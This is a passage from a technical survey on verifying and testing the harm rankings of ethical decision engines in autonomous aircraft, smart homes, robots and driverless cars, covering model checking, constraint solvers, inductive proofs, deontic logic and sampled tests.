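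The ranking for this phase puts the runway lights above the aircraft, although the lights are property and the general order puts property below the aircraft. Dennis and colleagues describe each phase's ranking as a refinement of the general order, so either the ranking is wrong or the designers intended an exception and did not record it. Running the example cannot reveal the mismatch, because the left turn is still the best option if ranks 1 and 2 are swapped.

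A separate check could find it. For every pair of outcomes in a phase, a program would look up the general concerns they violate and confirm that the outcomes are ranked in the same order as those concerns. With four outcomes, there are only six pairs to check. However, the prototype stores each phase's ranking directly, without links to the general concerns, so an engineer would have to add them first.

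The rule for comparing plans also exists in two versions. In the 2021 slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis states that if the worst concerns two plans violate are equally bad, the plan that violates more concerns is worse. Suppose plan A violates one concern of rank 3 and one of rank 2, while plan B violates a different concern of rank 3 and two of rank 1. The original rule prefers plan B because it violates nothing at rank 2, while the version in the slides prefers plan A because it violates fewer concerns in total. The two versions agree on the published aircraft examples, but anyone writing a reference ranking would need to know which one the designers meant.

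### Landing sites and failed plans

Dennis lists three ways the researchers used AJPF to check the aircraft agents. One used unnamed plans and covered every combination of violated concerns, much like the 2014 check of the Java engine. Another fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available. The third varied whether the plans succeeded.

Varying the available plans gave the emergency-landing check. Dennis and Fisher describe four possible landing sites:

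| Site | Concern violated |
|---|---|
| Empty field | none |
| Empty public road | property |
| Field with overhead power lines | property |
| Field containing people | people |

Each site may or may not be available, which gives 16 combinations. Dennis and Fisher report that they checked all of them with AJPF and confirmed that the aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is unavailable, "and so on" for the other sites. They do not give a running time.

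The property about the road is a weak test of the ranking. All 24 possible rankings of the four concerns satisfy it, even the 12 that put harm to property above harm to people, because landing in the empty field violates none of the concerns. Checking that the aircraft lands among people only if no other site is available would rule out those 12. The remaining 12 lead to the same choices in all 16 combinations, because no site has a label for harm to animals or to the aircraft itself. This scenario therefore cannot test where the ranking places those two concerns.

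The result also depends on the labels. In the earlier Ethan paper, the field with power lines puts the aircraft and objects on the ground at risk as well, so the road is the better choice. With the simpler labels in the table, the two sites tie.

For the check that varied success, the aircraft meets another aircraft head-on. It turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps approaching. The planner then offers three more plans:

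- Turn left, which breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2).
- Return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4).
- Make an emergency landing, which also risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4), as well as a collision with objects on the ground (rank 3) and a breach of the 500-foot rule (rank 2).

Ethan tries the left turn first and, if that fails, returns to base. AJPF explored every order in which the plans could succeed or fail, and let the intruder appear or disappear at any point. Dennis and colleagues proved four properties, one for each concern. Each property requires that, if the selected plan violates the concern, every other untried plan violates that concern or another listed as at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on an iMac with 4 GB of memory.

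Like the properties for the Java engine, these four can hold even when the agent chooses a worse option. Suppose the left turn has failed and a faulty agent chooses the emergency landing over returning to base, which is the better option. All four properties still hold, because returning to base also risks a collision with an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues note that further, similar properties can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option.

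*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) qualifies the resulting guarantee by stating that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Those beliefs include the planner's labels and the current phase of flight. If the aircraft is on the ground but the agent believes it is in the air, the agent will correctly apply the ranking for flight when it should be using the one for the ground.

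### When several contexts hold at once

A context is a kind of situation in which a particular ranking applies, such as a phase of flight. If the aircraft is always in exactly one phase, the number of combinations to check grows only in proportion to the number of phases. Four plans and four concerns give 65,536 combinations for one phase, so eight phases give 524,288. Ethan relies on exactly one context applying at a time and on the designers knowing every context in advance.

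When contexts can overlap, the number of cases grows faster, because each further condition doubles it. The rankings from different contexts may also be impossible to combine into a single ranking. In the Ethan paper's example, one context ranks outcome 2 above outcome 1, and another ranks outcome 3 above outcome 1. If both contexts apply, the rankings don't determine whether outcome 2 or outcome 3 is worse.

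Juno, a later BDI system for a smart home, allows contexts to overlap. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, give each context a guard formula, a logical condition such as "night" or "night and awake". When the agent's beliefs make the guard true, Juno updates its ethical encoding, the data it uses to judge actions. An update can change the value of an outcome, add a goal or a background fact, or change whether an outcome counts as good or bad for someone.

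In a simple example, a home switches off a light if the total value of doing so is above zero. Having the light off is always worth 1, because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening, and 0 at night.

| Context | Poor visibility with the light off? | Total value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | no | 1 | switch off |
| Evening | yes | 1 − 10 = −9 | leave on |
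| Night | yes | 1 + 0 = 1 | switch off |

At the start of each reasoning cycle, Juno returns to a default encoding and applies the update of every context whose guard is true. This makes checking easier because old updates do not build up. Apart from a few stored beliefs about obligations, the agent's judgement depends only on what is true now.

When Juno applies several updates, their order could affect the result. Dennis and colleagues therefore require the contexts to be consistent. If two guards can be true at the same time, their updates must agree wherever both set a value for the same outcome, or both define how that outcome affects the same person.

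For example, one of their contexts assigns a value of 0 to being able to see when it is night. Another assigns it a positive value when it is night and people are awake. A home that used both would break the condition, because whenever the second guard is true, the first is too. Changing the first guard to "night and asleep" would solve the problem. The condition also requires the designer to establish which guards exclude each other. For instance, the designer has to specify that day and night cannot coincide, and a faulty sensor could still report both.

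Consistent contexts can still produce a bad choice together. Suppose that in a fire the home can either evacuate the residents, whose safety is worth 50, or turn on the games console to keep the children quiet. Three contexts each assign a value of 20 to a different benefit of quiet children: a parent can watch television, a parent can wrap presents, or a baby can sleep. (The 50 comes from one of the paper's examples; the rest is invented.) With one or two of these contexts active, the home evacuates the residents, because 20 and 40 are both less than 50. With all three, the console is worth 60, so the home turns it on instead. The contexts are consistent because they set values for different outcomes, so only a check of all three together would reveal the fault.

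### What the Juno check proved

AJPF can run such a check. Dennis and colleagues had it try every combination of true and false guards and every possible sequence of changes between them. Their smart home example depends on facts such as whether it is night, whether people are awake, whether there is a fire, whether the children are noisy, and whether a parent wants to watch television or wrap presents. Six such facts give 64 combinations and 4,096 possible steps from one combination to the next (our calculation).

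They proved one property, that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. It held for two agents. The first adds up the values of the consequences and takes the best total. The second starts by ruling out actions that use a person only as a means to someone else's end, following Immanuel Kant, and then chooses among the rest by the same totals. This agent turns on the console so that a parent can wrap presents, which also benefits the children, but not so that the parent can watch television. Dennis and colleagues report no running times or numbers of states. (A third Juno agent, based on a different theory, did not evacuate a dark house in a fire, a case that a later section covers.)

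The paper's stated aim is to verify that all contexts respect key values, but the reported proof covers only evacuation in a fire. The proof would not detect a home that left people in the dark every evening. The property also requires evacuation only "eventually", with no deadline, so an agent that ran the games console for an hour before evacuating would satisfy it. Requiring evacuation to be the agent's next action would be stricter.

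A check like this may be most useful once the home is in use. Dennis and colleagues expect residents to change the encoding themselves, for instance as their views on screen time change, and trial and error is a poor way to find out whether the system will still evacuate the house. A counterexample would show the resident a situation in which the new settings fail. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values could recheck itself against standard scenarios and report any conflict.

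### Harmless steps that lead to harmful choices

AJPF explored every sequence of contexts for Juno and every order in which the aircraft's plans could fail. But in both checks, what happened next did not depend on the consequences of the agent's earlier choices. In practice, an early choice can remove later options. On the grid in the previous section, for example, a harmless first move left the robot on the wrong side of the hole.

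An aircraft that is low on fuel could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it can land in an empty field now or fly on towards its base. Neither plan violates a concern, so they tie, and the aircraft flies on because that brings it closer to its goal. Ten minutes later it has to land, and only a road and a field full of people are within reach. It correctly chooses the road. Both decisions follow the ranking, and the landing-site check would accept them because it covers every set of available sites but not the earlier decisions that left the aircraft with so few.

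Checking sequences of actions requires a model of the situation each action leads to. It also has to cover many more cases, because four possible actions at each of ten steps give 1,048,576 sequences. Dennis's slides list reasoning over sequences of actions as an open question.

Probabilities add to the difficulty. Ethan's planner labels each plan with every concern the plan might violate, and the agent treats each label as a violation, however unlikely. A plan with a 1% risk of hitting a person therefore ranks below one that is certain to smash the runway lights. Some designers would want this, but others would want the size of the risk to count.

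### Planning over sequences and risks

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. The solution is a policy, which specifies what to do in every state at every time.

The example concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it. In the small version of the problem, a delivery will arrive in two hours, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits. If he steals Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die.

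If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected value of −1.5 − 1.5 − 2 = −5. Waiting for one hour has an expected value of −6. Waiting for both hours gives Hal a 16% chance of survival, so its expected value is −8.4.

With these numbers, stealing is better over one hour and over two. But suppose stealing were riskier, with an expected value of −7. An engine that considered one hour at a time would then wait in the first hour, because −6 is better than −7, and wait again in the second. Its choices would add up to −8.4, which is worse than the −7 from stealing at the start, but checking each hour's choice separately would not reveal this.

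Kolker and colleagues rank moral theories instead of harms. One theory might count deaths, and another might forbid any chance of breaking the law. The ranking is a weak lexicographic order, in which two theories may share a rank. Hal steals the insulin if the theory about deaths is ranked highest, and waits if the theory about the law is.

If theories of equal rank conflict, the planner uses a procedure based on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection. For each possible outcome of a policy, the planner looks for objections to having chosen that policy. There is an objection under a theory if, by that theory's standards, another policy could have led to a better outcome and was also expected to do better. An objection under a lower-ranked theory does not count if the chosen policy is better under a higher-ranked one. The planner multiplies the number of objections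 for each outcome by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each policy and selects the policy with the lowest total.

In the full experiment, the delivery arrives after 200 minutes and Hal can act every ten minutes. The model has 286 combinations of state and time. In this table, the "Hal" theory counts only Hal's welfare and the "Carla" theory counts only Carla's.

| Ranking of theories | Policy | Objections | Time |
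|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | steal | 0.109 | 52 ms |
| Hal above Carla | steal | 0 | 66 ms |
| Carla above Hal | wait | 0 | 53 ms |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing equal | steal | 0.237 | 70 ms |

The first two rankings lead to the same expected results for both people. If the designers meant the two lives to count equally and a programmer ranked Hal above Carla, Hal's behaviour in this scenario would not reveal the error. A scenario in which Carla was in greater danger might reveal it. Kolker and colleagues note that when Hal is ranked first, any chance of saving him justifies a risk to Carla. Expected values rarely tie exactly, so under a strict order the lower-ranked theory will seldom affect the choice.

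Kolker and colleagues compare some of their planner's results with intuition, but they report no formal verification of the planner or its policies. They expect the time and memory the planner needs to grow exponentially, and they recommend it for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

Checking a finished policy is easier than finding one. Once the policy fixes every action, the outcome depends only on chance, and a tool such as PRISM, which Dennis and colleagues used for the grid, can calculate the probability that Hal or Carla dies. Showing that this policy ranks above all others is much harder. With just two actions for each of the 286 combinations of state and time, there would be about 10⁸⁶ policies. The two-hour version has only three courses of action: stealing at once (−5), waiting an hour and then stealing (−8), and waiting throughout (−8.4). For a problem of that size,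 a reference program could compare the planner's answer with every alternative.

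## Logical proof and constraint solving in place of enumeration

Eight kinds of harm and four actions give 4.3 billion outcome combinations, and sequences of actions give far more. An engineer can sometimes check them all without running the engine on each one, either by having a solver search for a wrong choice or by proving from the engine's design that it never makes one. Examples and counts below without a named source follow from the definitions.

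### Asking a solver for a wrong choice

A constraint solver is a program that takes a list of conditions on some unknowns and either finds values that meet them all or proves that none exist. To check a decision engine, the engineer writes conditions that describe a wrong choice.

Take the delivery robot's 6-4-3 engine, which adds up weights for harm to a person, an animal and property. Let *p*₁, *a*₁ and *d*₁ record whether action 1 causes each of these harms, and *p*₂, *a*₂ and *d*₂ do the same for action 2. The query has three conditions:

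1. Each of the six unknowns is 0 or 1.
2. The designers prefer action 1: 4*p*₁ + 2*a*₁ + *d*₁ < 4*p*₂ + 2*a*₂ + *d*₂.
3. The engine accepts action 2: 6*p*₁ + 4*a*₁ + 3*d*₁ ≥ 6*p*₂ + 4*a*₂ + 3*d*₂.

In the second condition, each row of harms is written as a binary number, which gives the intended ranking. The solver returns *p*₁ = 0, *a*₁ = 1, *d*₁ = 1 and *p*₂ = 1, *a*₂ = 0, *d*₂ = 0, the only values that meet the conditions. This is the wrong choice from the earlier table, where the engine injures a person (total 6) to spare an animal and property (total 7).

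A short argument by cases makes it unnecessary to try all 64 combinations. If both actions injure the person, or neither does, action 1 must do better on the animal, or tie there and do better on property. Its total is then lower by at least 1, so condition 3 fails. If only action 2 injures the person, condition 3 requires action 1's lesser harms to total at least 6 more than action 2's. A difference of 3 or 4 is too small, so action 1 must cause both lesser harms and action 2 neither. Solvers rule out large groups of combinations in a similar way, but their worst-case running time still grows exponentially.

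If the programmer raises the weight for a person to 8, the total weight of the lesser harms would have to be 8 higher, but it can be at most 7 higher. The solver reports that no values meet the conditions, which proves that the repaired engine is right for every pair of actions. The result extends to longer lists because each action's total depends only on that action. With a weight of 7, the solver finds the tie between 7 and 7 only because condition 3 uses "at least". If an engineer wrote "more than" instead, the solver would find no values and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the engine was right.

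A contradictory query also produces a false all-clear. If the engineer mistypes condition 1 so that no number satisfies it, the solver will correctly report that no values satisfy the query. The engineer can catch this mistake by running the query again without condition 3, which should produce many answers.

### Numbers as the computer stores them

The query models the engine's arithmetic, but the program may compute something different. Suppose a Java engine tracks eight kinds of harm for up to 15 individuals, using the smallest weights that work: 1, 16, 16², up to 16⁷ = 268,435,456. These weights are correct in exact arithmetic, but Java's standard integer type only holds values up to 2,147,483,647, and eight injuries at the top weight add up to 2,147,483,648. The total wraps round to a large negative number, so the engine ranks injuring eight people as better than harming nobody.

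Enumeration is impractical here, because two actions give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. A solver that treats numbers as the computer stores them can find the error, which a solver working with ideal whole numbers will miss. Tools that take the program itself as input also avoid the risk of miscopying it into the query. Luckcuck lists two, CBMC for C programs and JBMC for Java. Both are bounded model checkers, which translate a program into a solver query and follow its loops up to a set number of repetitions.

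### A proof for any number of actions

Some engines instead filter the actions one harm at a time, from the gravest down, and keep those with the lowest count at each step. A proof by induction shows that the result is correct for any number of actions, harms and individuals.

The claim is that after *i* filters, the survivors are exactly the actions that no other action beats on the *i* gravest harms.

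- Before the first filter, the engine has compared nothing, so no action beats any other and all of them survive.
- Suppose the claim holds after *i* − 1 filters. The survivors then have identical counts for the first *i* − 1 harms, since otherwise one would beat another. Every action already removed loses to them on those harms, and a lesser harm cannot reverse that. Among the survivors, only harm *i* can make a difference, and the next filter keeps exactly those with the lowest count for it. The claim therefore holds after *i* filters.

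The actions left after the last filter are the ones the intended ranking accepts. At least one always remains, because any non-empty list of counts has a lowest value.

The proof assumes several things about the code. Each filter must keep every tied action. Suppose it keeps only the first, and the actions are listed as "damage property" and then "harm nobody". Both tie on injury to people, so the robot damages property for no reason. Each filter must also work on the actions the previous filter kept rather than the full list, and the loop must run through all the harms in the right order. The counts must stay fixed during the choice, so the program must not rerun its simulator between filters. The comparison must also be exact. If a filter keeps actions that are only nearly as good as the best, the remaining actions no longer have identical counts and the second step of the proof fails.

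The induction proves that the two-filter engine of Dennis and colleagues always puts the human total first, but not that this total is the right one. Under that total, three collisions still outweigh a fall.

A tool can check the argument against code. In Dafny, which the Safe-ROS researchers also used, the programmer writes the claim about the survivors next to the loop, and the tool tries to prove that each pass through the loop keeps the claim true. Luckcuck describes a study in which researchers modelled a robot arm's grasping algorithm in Dafny and used its underlying solver to verify three safety properties automatically.

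### Obligations instead of rankings

Much published work on proving ethical properties uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, explain why the ordinary logic of necessity is unsuitable. If "the car must not hit anyone" means that it necessarily hits nobody, then a collision contradicts the rule, and anything follows from a contradiction. A ranking of harms matters most when every action breaks some rule, and in those cases this logic gives no guidance. Several deontic logics are built for such cases, and *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) automates a wide range of them within one framework.

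Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a logic by the philosopher John Horty in which every possible future has a numerical value. Their model checker calculates the best and worst value that could follow each action the car can take. It discards any action whose best value is lower than another action's worst. The car is obliged to ensure something if all the remaining actions guarantee it.

They applied the checker to a model of a controller for joining and leaving a motorway, with a second car nearby. At one point the car can yield or refuse to yield. With the first set of weights, yielding was the only optimal action, and the checker confirmed that the car had an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step. With a second set, refusing to yield was also optimal, and the car no longer had that obligation and was permitted to drive aggressively.

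This check is useful to anyone who sets weights, because it translates numbers into statements that a designer can accept or reject. But it does not test a ranking of harms, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas stress that having an obligation is different from meeting it. The checker's answer may also differ from what the controller does. For example, waiting might lead to futures worth between −3 and −1, and crossing to futures worth between −6 and −2. Waiting has both the better worst case and the better best case, but its worst value is below crossing's best, so the checker keeps both actions and finds no obligation to wait. A controller that chooses by the worst case would still wait every time.

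Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also use the logic to derive that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules proposed by Intel's Mobileye division, allows a car to facilitate an accident between two other cars, for instance by changing lanes suddenly. The rules hold a car responsible only for accidents between itself and others. If designers left accidents between other cars out of a ranking of harms, comparing the engine with that ranking would not reveal the omission.

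Two later studies verify other kinds of properties. According to Drechsler and Plump, Priya and Rao (2025) combine obligations with statements about time and use automated theorem proving to check fairness and explainability, neither of which is a ranking of harms. Their test cases are a loan-prediction system and COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending.

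Ghosh and Smith (2026) address a problem closer to that of the robot beside the hole. According to Drechsler and Plump, they classify an uncrewed aircraft's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and use model checking to analyse its behaviour, including when the context changes. With these classes, model checking can show that the aircraft avoids forbidden actions when it has a permitted one. But if every available action is forbidden, the classes alone cannot show which is least bad. For example, if an engine could only injure a person or injure an animal, and both were forbidden, it would pass the check even if it injured the person.

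### Rules with exceptions

Designers may state priorities as exceptions instead of ranks. "Tell the truth unless this endangers a life" puts life above truthfulness without any numbers. Drechsler and Plump prefer to rank the two separately, so that the ranking permits lying to an attacker who asks where someone is. Their illustrative list has eight properties, which can clash in 28 pairs. A full ranking settles all 28, whereas a designer who writes exceptions has to anticipate each clash.

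Researchers have built solver-based tools to find faults that designers missed in SLEEC rules, which are named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns they express. A rule has the form "when this happens, do that, unless …", often with a time limit. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translate such rules into logic and use a solver to look for conflicts, redundant rules and other faults.

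Their most relevant check is for situational conflicts, where two usually compatible rules clash in particular circumstances. In one example, a care robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support, but another rule forbids it to open them for 30 minutes after a certain request. If the request comes five minutes after the call, the robot can wait and still open them in time. If it comes ten minutes after the call and the curtains are still closed, the ban covers the rest of the 40 minutes, so the robot must break one of the rules.

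To find such cases, the solver would ideally look for a situation in which every possible continuation breaks a rule. That query is hard, so Feng and colleagues instead search for a simpler situation, in which a rule has just come into force but other rules already block everything it requires. Any conflict found this way is real. However, the search misses what they call transitive conflicts, in which no response is blocked at that moment, so finding no conflicts does not prove that the rules never clash.

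The evaluation covered 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots, a hospital triage system and software that monitors drivers' attention. The solver found 20 situational conflicts and took less than a minute per system. Lawyers, ethicists, engineers and others had already reviewed the rules together by hand and missed these conflicts. Each conflict involved two or three rules and arose only under narrow conditions, which helps explain why the reviewers overlooked it. The rule writers were co-authors of the paper, but a separate group developed the method.

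A conflict between rules shows where a priority is missing, but people still have to supply it. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), the same tool found a conflict that arises when a patient changes their consent during outdoor monitoring. The new consent required the system to stop monitoring, but its monitoring goal required it to carry on, so the controller could neither stop nor continue. The designers have to decide whether consent or health comes first because the solver cannot determine which should. Even when the rules don't conflict, a separate check is needed to show that the robot's program follows them.

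### When the order is only partial

Some designers deliberately leave parts of a ranking open. A rulebook for a driverless car is a set of driving rules with a partial order, which ranks some pairs of rules and leaves others unranked. The German rule on accident avoidance also gives only a partial order.

With a partial order, one action beats another if it does better on at least one harm and, for every harm on which it does worse, does better on some higher-ranked harm. Suppose injury to a person ranks above both injury to an animal and damage to property, and the last two are not ranked against each other. This order settles 26 of the 28 pairs of harm sets. The other two pairs are choices between an injured animal and damaged property, one where no person is injured and one where a person is injured either way.

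To check an engine against the partial order, the engineer replaces condition 2 of the query with this definition. The 6-4-3 engine still fails with the same counterexample, because protecting the person outranks both lesser harms. Engines with weights of 8-4-3 and 8-3-4 both pass, although the first spares the animal and the second spares the property. That is the right result if the designers have no preference between the two, but if they have one and forgot to state it, the check cannot detect the omission.

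Two actions can also be incomparable without being tied. Suppose action A damages one item of property, B injures one animal and C damages two items. Neither A nor C can be compared with B, but A beats C. An engine that goes through the list C, B, A and compares each new action only with the last one it kept will keep all three, so the controller may choose to damage two items when one would have been enough. The same code would work for a complete ranking, because if A ties with B and B ties with C, A must also tie with C. The induction above fails for the same reason, since actions that survive a partial comparison need not have identical counts.

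Giving two harms the same rank does not create a partial order. In Drechsler and Plump's engine, an action that violates one property ranks above an action that violates two others of equal rank, whereas a partial order would leave the choice between them undecided. They suggest partial orders as a possible extension, since a complete ranking may be too rigid. Their October 2026 paper proposes the engine and gives worked examples, but reports no verification of it. The six properties in its printed program give only 4,096 combinations for two actions, so a simple test program could check every one.

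### Cost, reach and expertise

| Method | What a pass covers | What the engineer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Running every combination | the actual program, within the bounds | a test program and a reference ranking |
| Solver query | every combination the query allows, sometimes without a bound on individuals | an accurate description of the engine, or a tool that reads its code |
| Induction | any number of actions, harms and individuals | a proof and evidence that the code meets its assumptions |

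Luckcuck considers model checking relatively easy to use because it is automatic, and easy to understand because it examines every state. Theorem proving can handle infinitely many states, but he finds it harder to learn and its results harder to explain to people without a mathematical background. Automation helps only partly. He cites a proof that a ground rover avoids collisions, in which the tool completed 85% of the steps and specialists had to do the rest.

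Computer time is often a small part of the total time a check takes. Feng and colleagues spent about 140 hours developing, collecting and evaluating their nine case studies, while the solver needed less than five minutes for all nine. The participants estimated that using the tool earlier would have saved them at least ten hours of manual review. However, for the conditional obligations that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas check, computer time can grow exponentially with the number of steps the condition looks ahead.

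Rule-checking tools also differ in how much expertise they require. The rules are close to ordinary English, but *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) notes that non-technical users struggle with the counterexamples from an earlier checker, SLEECVAL, and its tool uses a language model to help explain them. The tool by Feng and colleagues highlights the conflicting clauses instead, and its later version, described in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), offers five checks in one editor. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) argues that classical logic, which much existing software supports, is enough for these kinds of rules, so engineers may not need specialised logic either.

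For a filtering engine, an inductive proof combined with tests of the real code probably gives convincing evidence with the least effort. The proof covers lists of any length, and running the code on the 4,096 combinations of four actions and three harms would expose a filter that drops ties or a loop that stops one harm too early.

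## Sampled tests for engines that cannot be enumerated

Some decision engines have too many possible inputs to test every one, and no readable rules to base a proof on. A tester can then only run the engine on a sample of situations and estimate how it behaves in the rest. Calculations below without a named source follow from the definitions.

### What a sample can miss

The delivery robot's 6-4-3 engine is useful for testing sampling because its faults are known exactly. In 2 of its 64 cases, it injures a person to avoid harming both an animal and property. If a tester draws 50 cases at random, with repeats allowed, each draw has a 62 in 64 chance of missing the fault, so all 50 miss it with probability (62/64)⁵⁰, or about 20%. Avoiding repeats would lower this to 4.5%, but only because 50 cases are most of the 64.

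Combinatorial testing picks cases more systematically. The tester chooses a number *t* and builds a set of cases in which every combination of values of any *t* inputs occurs at least once. This is called *t*-wise coverage, or pairwise coverage when *t* is 2. The method relies on most faults depending on only a few inputs. An engine with eight harms and four actions has 32 yes-or-no inputs and 4.3 billion combinations, but eight well-chosen cases are enough for pairwise coverage.

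A test set can include every combination of values for any five of an engine's six inputs and still miss a ranking fault. For the 6-4-3 engine, one such set is the 32 cases in which the two actions cause an even number of harms in total. It includes every combination of any five inputs because the sixth can always be set to make the total even. But the engine makes its faulty choice when one action causes two harms and the other causes one, a total of three, so none of the 32 cases reveals the fault.

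The other 32 cases, with an odd total, have the same coverage and include both wrong choices. However, they miss a cruder fault, in which an engine swaps the two lesser harms by using weights of 4 for a person, 1 for an animal and 2 for property. All four of that engine's wrong choices have an even total. Two sets of tests with identical coverage can therefore detect different faults. Coverage of a few inputs is a poor guide here because the engine compares whole rows, and a mistake about two rows may depend on every entry in both.

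### How much a clean run proves

Random tests have one advantage over hand-picked ones, which is that a run without failures puts a limit on the failure rate. Suppose the engine chooses wrongly in a share *p* of the situations from which the tester draws. Then *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*.

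The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 50 passes, the failure rate could still be about 6%, so 50 passes can't rule out the 6-4-3 engine's rate of 3.1%. Lowering the limit to 3.1% takes 95 random tests, while a complete check takes only 64 runs, so a complete check is better for an engine this small. For the engine with 4.3 billion combinations, 10,000 passes lower the limit to 0.03%, but 1.3 million choices could still be wrong.

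The limit holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. Uniform sampling gives every combination the same weight, but a farm robot may have to choose between harming a person and harming an animal far more often than a warehouse robot. Recorded everyday situations rarely contain a conflict between harms, so an engine with a reversed ranking could pass thousands of them.

Charisi and colleagues consider testing a practical alternative to full formal verification, especially where real devices are involved. Testing is less exhaustive than a proof but can cover many more kinds of situation. They also suggest that the requirement itself could be statistical, defined as an envelope around a large and possibly random set of test cases. A regulator adopting this idea would have to specify how to draw the cases and how many the system must pass.

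### Choosing the situations

Random tests mostly produce easy choices, on which all sensible rankings give the same answer. Three frameworks for testing ethical decisions search for harder ones.

*On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making* (Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, King's College London, 2023) proposes treating this as a search for situations in which ethical principles conflict. It also suggests spreading the tests widely and measuring their spread by *t*-wise coverage of the choices among actions. In the paper's example, a driverless car should respect human lives, give way to ambulances and avoid damaging other cars. Pairwise coverage would require one test in which giving way means hitting another car, one in which it means hitting a pedestrian, and so on.

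This seems a better use of combinatorial testing than covering raw inputs, because every test contains a conflict. It would still miss the 6-4-3 fault, which appears only when two lesser harms together are weighed against a graver one. Akintunde and colleagues describe an architecture but report no experiments, so nobody yet knows how many faults this approach would find.

*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Saab, is for systems whose every test requires a resource-intensive simulation. It uses two statistical models that improve with each test. One predicts measurable results, such as cost, from a description of the situation. The other predicts how much a stakeholder would like those results, based on comparisons of two results at a time. The software chooses the next pair of situations by looking for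 those that would give both models the most information and that the stakeholder is likely to prefer.

Parashar and colleagues tried this on three simulated problems: placing small generators in a power grid, fighting fires with a drone, and planning routes through a city. The larger grid had 40 adjustable parameters, and the fire problem had 30, of which only nine affected the outcome. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. SEED-SET produced up to twice as many optimal test cases as the methods they compared it with, and its coverage of large search spaces was up to 1.25 times theirs.

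The 3/*n* limit does not apply to such tests, because each one depends on the results of earlier ones. The software also searches for whatever the stakeholder's criterion favours. In the fire problem, the criterion favoured high damage from the fire retardant and a high risk of the fire spreading, so the search led to difficult situations. In the grid problem, it favoured good service to neglected areas and low cost, so the search led to good designs. Neither search estimates how often the system goes wrong in normal use.

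*ERTS* (Chaudhari, 2026), the third framework, slightly changes existing dilemmas. It describes each action by up to 22 features between 0 and 1, such as harm to others, fairness and deception. Seventeen kinds of perturbation imitate ways someone might manipulate a decision, such as playing down harm or invoking an authority. No feature may change by more than 0.5, and the changes to one action may total at most 2. Another constraint keeps related features consistent, so that harm and welfare do not both rise.

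Chaudhari ran 250 tests on each of six systems, applying five random perturbations to each of 50 dilemmas. Four of the systems were simple programs, including one that minimises a weighted sum of harms. Two were language models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B.

### Judging the answers

For a small engine, a reference ranking can judge every answer. These frameworks need other judges, and their judges have faults of their own.

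Akintunde and colleagues give each action a value and pass the system if its action comes within a set tolerance of the best one. For the driverless car, failing to give way to the ambulance is worth −1, damaging a car −0.5 and hitting a person −2. A car that blocks the ambulance to avoid damaging another vehicle should therefore fail, and one that blocks it to avoid hitting a person should pass. But the first two values are only 0.5 apart, so with a tolerance of 0.5 the test would pass a car that blocks the ambulance to avoid damaging another vehicle. To preserve the ranking, the tolerance must be smaller than the smallest gap in value between any two outcomes that the designers want to distinguish.

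They expect such mistakes and include a way to correct them. People affected by the system review a selection of the verdicts, and software adjusts the values wherever they disagree. The process ends when the reviewers accept the verdicts, whether or not the system passes. This validates the judge, but it also relies on a sample.

In SEED-SET's main experiments, the language model GPT-4o stands in for the stakeholders. It receives a written criterion and two sets of results, and chooses between them. For the grid, the criterion puts service to neglected areas first, but if two plans differ on this by no more than 0.5, the cheaper plan wins. Parashar and colleagues, however, measure success with a weighted sum, the service score minus half the cost, which can rank plans differently. In an invented example, one plan scores 3 for service and costs 4, and another scores 2 and costs 1. The first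 plan wins under the criterion, but the second has the higher weighted sum, 1.5 against 1.

The criterion can also produce cycles, as the earlier rule that ignored small differences in injury did. Take three plans with service scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 and costs of 3, 2 and 1. The second beats the first on cost and the third beats the second on cost, but the first beats the third on service. SEED-SET assumes that a single fixed utility score underlies a stakeholder's choices, and no such score can reproduce a cycle. Parashar and colleagues compared their weighted sum with ratings based on GPT-4o's own choices and found that the trends roughly matched. This supports using the sum to measure overall progress, but it could still put individual pairs in the wrong order.

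The researchers also varied GPT-4o's settings and instructions and replaced the model itself in the fire problem, and the average scores stayed between 5.2 and 5.4. The language model's scores are therefore stable, but that does not show that they agree with the judgments of the people it stands in for. MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* reports that the researchers still need a user study to find out whether the chosen situations help with real decisions. SEED-SET also requires a complete list of measurable results in advance, so it has the same weakness as any fixed list of harms.

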